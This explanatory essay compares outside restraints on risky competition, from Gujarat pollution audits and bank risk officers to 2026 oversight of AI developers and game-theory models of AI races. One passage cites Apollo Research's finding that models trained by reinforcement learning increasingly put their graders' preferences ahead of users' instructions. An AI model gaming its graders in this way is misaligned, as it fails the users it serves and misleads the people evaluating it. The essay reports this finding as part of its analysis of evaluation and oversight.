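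The official inquiry into the disaster also shows why it matters what inspectors look at. BP had reported that injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999, but *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, describes a series of serious accidents at BP over the same period, including a refinery explosion that killed 15 people in 2005. Investigators found that before the explosion, BP's managers measured and rewarded personal safety, such as avoiding falls, while neglecting the equipment and procedures that prevent explosions. A company that compared itself with competitors only on injury rates could look like a leader in safety while its most important safeguards decayed.

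### Auditors whom the client cannot choose

An outside auditor does little good if the auditor needs to please the company. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. Plants could choose whom to hire, so auditors competed for their business, much as New York's garages competed for drivers and rating agencies for banks. The usual fee was about 24,000 rupees, but honest measurements at a typical plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

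In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to test reformed audits. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system and left the other 240 under the old rules.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
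| Payment | The plant paid, usually about 24,000 rupees | A central fund paid an average of 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements | None that auditors expected | Independent engineers re-checked 20% of readings |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | Added in the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | About 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. For one kind of air pollution, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, but re-checks found that 59% were. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported more honestly at the plants with reformed audits, so the improvement came from the system rather than from hiring more honest people.

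About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with reformed audits than at the others. For a common measure of water pollution, a reduction of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, where the legal limit is 30. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

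Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The regulator's penalties explain this well. It threatened to close a plant, or ordered its power cut off, in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was just above the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Honest audits reduced pollution because the regulator was ready to act on them, and they did so mainly where it imposed severe penalties.

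The exact size of the effect is uncertain. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of it, and the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of the most extreme readings, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine. They also estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, but called these figures far from definitive.

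The reform separated auditors' income from what they reported. Strict auditors also no longer had to fear losing clients to lenient rivals, and the higher fee let them spend enough time on measurements. For the plants, the reform made a penalty more likely. The researchers introduced most of these changes together, so they could not measure the effect of each one separately, although reported pollution rose sharply when the bonus for accuracy began.

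This makes it risky to copy only part of the reform. 3ie, which helped to fund the research, reports that Gujarat's revised audit scheme of January 2015 drew on the trial. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* confirms that the scheme included random assignment and re-checks. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also require random assignment, but left fees and payment arrangements to later guidelines. If a plant can still pay its auditor directly, it may be able to bargain for a more favourable report.

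### Risk officers who can say no

A company can also create internal restraints. Before the financial crisis, many banks had a chief risk officer, but some of these officers had far more influence than others. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) measured that influence at the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks.

The index gave a bank a higher score if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was a senior executive and one of the five best paid, and if the officer's pay was close to the chief executive's. The score also rose if the board's risk committee met often and included an independent director with banking experience. Pay is an imperfect measure of power but a reasonable clue to whether a trader or chief executive would have to listen to the risk officer.

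Banks with high risk-management scores in 2006 held fewer of the riskier mortgage securities that lacked government backing, and traded fewer derivatives. Ellul and Yerramilli's published version, *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), reports that these banks also had fewer bad loans and better profits and share returns during the crisis. From 1995 to 2010, banks with stronger risk management had smaller losses on their worst trading days.

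Strong risk officers may not have caused all of this. A cautious board might appoint a powerful risk officer, but it would have avoided dangerous mortgages without one. Ellul and Yerramilli partly dealt with this problem by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any constant caution. They also allowed for the possibility that a bank's past risk influenced its later controls. But if a new chief executive makes a bank more cautious, its risk officer may gain power in the same year that its risk falls, and these methods may not separate the officer's effect from the chief executive's.

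A law that forces banks to appoint risk officers offers a cleaner test, because it also affects banks that did not want one. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) uses the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 as such a test. The Act required bank holding companies with more than $10 billion of assets to have a risk committee, and those with more than $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. However, a law can create the post more easily than it can give the officer influence, so even if the requirement had no effect on risk, a powerful officer might still have one.

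A chief risk officer can lose influence, as happened at Lehman Brothers in 2007, when managers moved theirs to another job while the bank was pursuing faster growth. The bank collapsed the following year. At UBS, a more powerful risk officer might have insisted on a prompt answer when a risk committee asked about the investment bank's mortgage risks.

A strong risk officer mainly changes what managers believe about the payoff, by making them look at dangers they would otherwise miss. An officer who can delay a deal until someone has checked it also gives managers more time. Having a risk officer does not show managers that rivals are being careful, so the officer has to win the same argument each time a competitor reports higher profits.

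### How long an inspection lasts

An inspection changes the payoff from taking a risk by making a penalty more likely, and it can reveal dangers that managers did not know about. Its effect may fade after the inspectors leave. In a study of Pennsylvania factories with 20 to 250 workers, John Mendeloff, Amelia Haviland and their colleagues found that inspections with penalties reduced injuries by 19% to 24% a year for the following two years. Inspections without penalties had no clear effect.

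Safety inspectors often visit workplaces after an unusually bad year, when injuries would probably fall even without an inspection. Levine and Toffel avoided this problem by studying randomised inspections in California. Injuries fell by about 9%, measured over the year of the inspection and the next four. A benefit lasting several years therefore seems realistic, though a smaller one than the Pennsylvania figures suggest.

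The same kind of inspection may become less effective over time. Wayne Gray and John Mendeloff found that inspections with penalties reduced serious injuries in American factories by about 19% between 1979 and 1985, 11% between 1987 and 1991, and only 1% between 1992 and 1998. Factories may already have fixed the hazards inspectors could find most easily.

Firms may also fix only the violations an inspector has recorded. *Safety regulation enforcement and production safety* (Fan, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 4,474 violation records from listed American manufacturers. Firms with more past violations were less likely to repeat the same violation, but they committed more violations of other kinds and more overall. A company fined for having no procedure for storing dangerous materials might write one without training its staff to follow it.

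This does not mean that inspections made the firms less safe, because a badly run company is likely to have many violations both before and after a visit. It does suggest that correcting one fault often fails to improve a company's wider approach to safety. Fan and colleagues found better results after larger fines, and at firms whose safety management had been certified under a voluntary international standard, though certified firms may have been more committed to safety from the start.

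Duflo and colleagues also tested more frequent government inspections in Gujarat. According to a summary of their research grant on Grantome, the extra inspections improved compliance only modestly and at high cost, because inspectors had to visit and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up. Better information about which plants were dirtiest seems to have achieved more than extra visits.

The frequency of inspections also matters. INPO inspects its members about every two years. The American workplace safety agency has so few inspectors that it would need more than a century to visit every workplace once. Even if the effect of a visit lasts five years, most employers will be unaffected by inspections nearly all the time.

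## Restraints being tried on AI developers

Until recently, outside testers usually saw a frontier AI model only shortly before its release. By then its developer may have been using it internally for a long time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests this late could not have caught the problem behind OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive or undermine their developers, wants evaluators to work inside the companies instead.

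Anthropic and OpenAI both gave some outside evaluators access during 2026. The US government also began seeing models before release, and Anthropic imposed a short waiting period on itself. Shared limits on capability, an industry standards body and new federal laws are still proposals.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

A developer that slows down needs to know that its rivals are slowing down too. Evaluators who can watch a model in training and talk to staff might be able to confirm this and find faults in time to fix them.

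In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow down so that safety work can keep up. He promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access that Anthropic's employees have. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this a "great idea" and said his company would do the same (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*).

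Anthropic opened its offices in October to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's terms are narrower, as the published details for two of the groups show:

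| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected tests |
| What the company can keep out of a report | Some confidential information | Confidential information, and staff remarks that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently | Confidential information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |

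Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment for the work and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Apollo and Transluce may at least explain publicly how the restrictions affected their conclusions.

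### What METR could publish

Two reports METR published on Anthropic on 5 November are the best evidence so far of what this kind of access can achieve. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe. But it publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which METR thought the models might already have crossed. There is no public sign that Anthropic changed a launch or a training run as a result.

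The main weakness of outside assessment is that developers can withhold evidence for competitive reasons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers an earlier pilot at four companies, reported almost no redactions that mattered to its conclusions.

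A committee of British MPs then asked Anthropic about the missing evidence. White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that it could not share the full report even with the committee. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic says the details would help its rivals, and it may well be right, but withholding them for that reason has weakened a safeguard meant to make competition safer.

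Critics also doubt that the evaluators are independent. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points to METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR's weak authority seems the more serious problem. The nuclear operators' institute could report a bad plant to a regulator with the power to close it, but no American law gives METR a similar regulator to turn to.

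Money creates another conflict. Anthropic has also hired the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator, and *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping clients use AI. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

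A company that chooses and pays its evaluator can favour a lenient one, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did. According to The Decoder, Anthropic earlier proposed legislation to deal with this by rating evaluators and assigning them to companies. No such system exists yet.

### The government's power to stop a release

In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, described the result as licensing in practice.

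The June action shows that the government can stop a developer from selling a model, at least for 19 days, but not that the models became any safer. Developers also have difficulty predicting when the government will act, because the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, as The Information reported in November.

This secrecy matters because a developer will feel less pressure to hurry only if it expects its rivals to face the same checks. An order against only one company, like the FAA's production limit for Boeing, could make it more afraid of falling behind.

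### Fourteen days or ninety

Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. The wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps create a better one and people have less and less time to check the results. According to White's letter, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" seen between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the increase to AI, though with substantial uncertainty.

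Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, for much stronger models. His plan would also require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous training. He opposes a general pause.

Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, points out that Anthropic's own wait is much shorter, at 14 days rather than 90. If a company produced a new generation every six months, a 14-day wait would add at most 8% to that time, and a 90-day wait about 49%. The real delay would be smaller, because staff could keep working with older models. The gap may roughly indicate how cautious Anthropic thinks it can be alone, although the company could also be treating the shorter wait as a trial.

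The 14-day wait is new, and nobody has measured its effect. A legal version would be harder to evade if an inspector could see which models a company was using, but lawmakers would have to define a "much stronger" model, and companies abroad might not have to wait. Huamani and Chan report that Amodei hopes for international agreements and thinks a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses is the most achievable. He thinks a speed limit on self-improvement would be much harder to negotiate, and a full pause hardest.

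### A shared limit on capability

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Like the cap on Boeing's production, this would reduce the reward for rushing, because a company that reached a limit first could not pass it until it had done the safety work.

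A limit needs a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity. This measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that came next. A model that always gave the right word a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so an agreement would bar models from going below a set perplexity without adequate safeguards.

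Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's perplexity figures on 4 December and offered to work with OpenAI. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought using it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. This can make a model much better at finishing difficult tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

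A limit on perplexity could steer companies towards reinforcement learning, a method that makes models harder to trust. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly put their graders' preferences ahead of users' instructions as this training went on. It would be more difficult to agree on a limit that used several measures, but such a limit would be harder to game.

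The proposal had been public for less than a week by 5 December and bound no company. Still, the exchange of figures is a small sign that rivals will share information that could make a limit possible.

### A standards body, and the law against collusion

Rubio-Licht (2026) writes in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. The talks followed a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He wants to model the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, an industry-funded organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight and can fine or ban them. Elon Musk suggested that developers, including Chinese ones, test each other's models. His proposal is closer to how nuclear operators inspect each other.

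As with Responsible Care, the body's value would depend on what happens to a company that fails its tests. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools, such as compulsory repairs. The talks have not produced a body, so there is no evidence of its effect.

Developers also worry about antitrust law. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of an investigation may deter companies from testing models together or sharing safety information, even when this would clearly help. The problem is greatest for a joint pause, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back their most valuable products. A leading developer quoted in Lawfare said it expected to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably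 did the same. Altman, however, has said OpenAI does not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

### Three proposals in Congress

A law would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying a regulator instead of making a deal with each other. It would also apply to companies that would never join a voluntary scheme. In December, the newsletter Transformer compared three major proposals, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

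| Proposal | How it would restrain developers | Likely weak point |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Evaluations, backed by the power to block a model | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before the release of an advanced model | A developer might still use an unapproved model internally |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm that models do to third parties, and possible limits on the growth of capabilities | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

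Of the restraints being tried, the SAFE AI Act would counter competitive pressure in the most ways. Liability would make accidents more expensive for developers, inspectors would make missing checks easier to discover, and a limit on growth would reduce the gain from hurrying. But if progress continues at its current pace, developers may release several generations of models within 18 months.

Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that AI legislation has largely stalled in the United States. Democrats have shown more interest in it and take control of both chambers of Congress in January, but President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto a bill.

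### Do the leading companies gain?

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, calls these plans "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to protect itself. Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that Sacks argues a slowdown arranged by the leading developers could preserve their lead. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, told his followers that a few companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

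Cheap Chinese models strengthen the suspicion. Stokel-Walker (2026) observes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that big American developers are warning of danger just as these models erode their commercial advantage. Olson adds that if China refused to join a slowdown, the United States might restrict Chinese models, which many American businesses use to save money.

The leaders clearly have something to gain, but some rules would help them more than others. Suppose the leader's capability is 12, a follower's is 9, and each can improve by 2 a year. A speed limit of 1 a year would keep the leader 3 ahead for as long as it lasted. With a capability limit of 13, the leader would reach the limit in six months and the follower would draw level after two years. Sacks's argument therefore fits a general speed limit better than the limit Altman and Brockman proposed. Amodei's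 waiting period could favour either leaders or followers. If it covered only the most capable models, followers could use the time to catch up.

The fixed costs of complying with any of these rules would favour large companies, since an audit that costs Anthropic very little could be a heavy expense for a start-up. Lawmakers could reduce this advantage by exempting developers whose models are far from the frontier. A company's self-interest is a reason to examine its proposal closely, but the proposal could still reduce danger.

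### When knowing more about rivals makes things worse

Several of these restraints would tell developers more about each other. This could correct exaggerated fears of competitors, since the structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey greatly overestimated the threat from theirs. But *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) found that information can also increase the danger. In the paper's model, each team has a certain level of skill and chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, and only the winner's precautions determine whether there is a disaster.

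For example, suppose two teams each have a skill level that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each picks a level of precaution from 0 to 1, and the team whose skill minus precaution is higher wins. The winner's chance of avoiding disaster equals its level of precaution, and each team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

If neither team knows its own skill or the other's, both choose a precaution of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both skill levels, the leader can take only as much precaution as it has lead, so the chance of disaster is 20% with a lead of 0.8 and 90% with a lead of 0.1. The average lead is a third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67%. The greater danger when the lead is small fits the evidence from sport that people take more risk in close contests.

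However, concealing rivals' progress would not necessarily help. In the same example, the average is also 67% if each team knows its own skill but not the other's. The safest case is the one in which teams don't know even their own skill, but real developers know a good deal about their own models.

A warning about safety can also reveal progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a developer that finds a dangerous ability in its own AI. If the developer publishes a warning, people can defend themselves, but a rival may conclude that the developer has made an important advance and work faster to catch up. Ding mentions Anthropic's April announcement that Claude Mythos Preview could find serious software flaws, which OpenAI's Sam Altman called "fear-based marketing". Ding acknowledges that public records cannot show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans.

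Warnings cause some pursuit in Ding's model when:

q > (c + h − v_L) / (v_H − v_L)

- q is the share of developers with a dangerous finding that have also made a major advance
- v_H is what the rival gains by speeding up if there has been such an advance, and v_L is what it gains if there has not
- c is the ordinary cost of speeding up
- h is the extra risk the rival sees in speeding up once it knows that the danger is real.

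In his numerical example, v_H is 10, v_L is 0, and c and h are both 3. The rival will therefore speed up only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance of a major advance. Since q is 70%, a warning from a randomly chosen developer would be enough to make it speed up. But advanced developers have more to lose from a chase, so they keep quiet more often. This lowers the share of warnings that come from advanced developers to 60%. At that share the rival is indifferent between speeding up and not, and it speeds up after some warnings but not others.

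Ding then compares a larger reward for warning the public with an additional, confidential channel that reaches defenders but not the rival:

| | Public warnings, modest reward | Public warnings, larger reward | Public or confidential, modest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced developers that report a danger | 18% | 33% | 31% |
| Other developers that report a danger | 28% | 50% | 33% |
| Public warnings after which the rival speeds up | 61% | 100% | 8% |
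| Change in the chance of an accident, in percentage points | −0.02 | +0.08 | −0.16 |

The larger reward produces more warnings, but it also makes the rival chase so much that accidents become more likely. The confidential channel works much better, even though Ding assumes it reaches fewer defenders. If the rival chased every public warning, advanced developers would all switch to confidential reports, and public warnings would no longer be a sign of progress. The rival therefore has little reason to chase them.

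This argument is theoretical and uses invented numbers, not data. It also assumes that the rival could still catch up, because news of an unbeatable lead would discourage the rival. Still, it partly justifies Anthropic's redactions, which keep technical details from competitors while letting METR see them. But the redactions may not achieve much, because the published conclusion that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast could itself alarm a rival.

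### When rivals can hold back together

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let firms watch each other over time and respond, which neither of those models does. They study two profit-seeking firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety research advances at a constant pace, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays behind the safety research. Once it moves ahead, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk may grow with how far ahead it is. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

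Three quantities decide whether the firms race or hold back:

- α is how fast a firm's profits grow as its own AI improves at full speed
- β is how fast they shrink as its rival's AI improves at full speed, and is smaller than α
- g is the pace of safety research, as a share of full speed.

If racing firms' rate of disaster is below (1 − g)(α − β), they cannot keep to the pace of safety research, because both earn more by racing. If it is above (1 − g)α, they can hold back together, and permanent racing is no longer stable. Between these limits, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Both would be better off holding back, but neither can bring that about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced.

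The upper limit is higher because a firm that slows down alone gives up its own growth and gets nothing in return. When both firms slow down, each avoids some of the damage from the other's progress. Faster safety research makes AI safer directly and also lowers both limits, which makes restraint easier to sustain.

Restraint is harder when progress is hidden. If rivals see new models only at release, a firm can break an agreement and build a lead before anyone responds. The table below applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to invented values: α is 1 a year, β is 0.6, g is 0.5, future profits lose value at a rate of 0.5 a year, and the risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research.

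| Chance of disaster in a year of racing | Longest time a firm can hide new models before restraint breaks down |
|---|---|
| 10% | Restraint is impossible even without hiding |
| 22% | About 7 months |
| 26% | About 14 months |
| 33% | About 35 months |
| 45% | No limit |

In the first row, two companies facing a 10% chance each year of a disaster that would destroy them both still race, because the profits are worth the risk to them. The model counts only the companies' own losses, so the public would want them to slow down long before they chose to. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms cared about harm to others, which liability laws are meant to make them do.

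The real industry also has more than two developers, and nobody can measure how far safety research has advanced. Either could make an agreement harder to keep than it is in the model.

The results on information conflict less than they seem to, because the models make different assumptions. Armstrong and his co-authors assume that each team chooses its precautions once, so a team can learn only how close the race is from news about a rival. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms keep adjusting, so the same news also reveals cheating and makes it less worthwhile. Developers that have agreed on a limit may therefore benefit from knowing whether the others are keeping to it, while news about rivals may only encourage developers with no agreement to hurry.

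Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could reveal hidden progress sooner. An evaluator could confirm that a company's internal models were within an agreed limit without publishing how they worked. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce does not yet allow this, because it forbids Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
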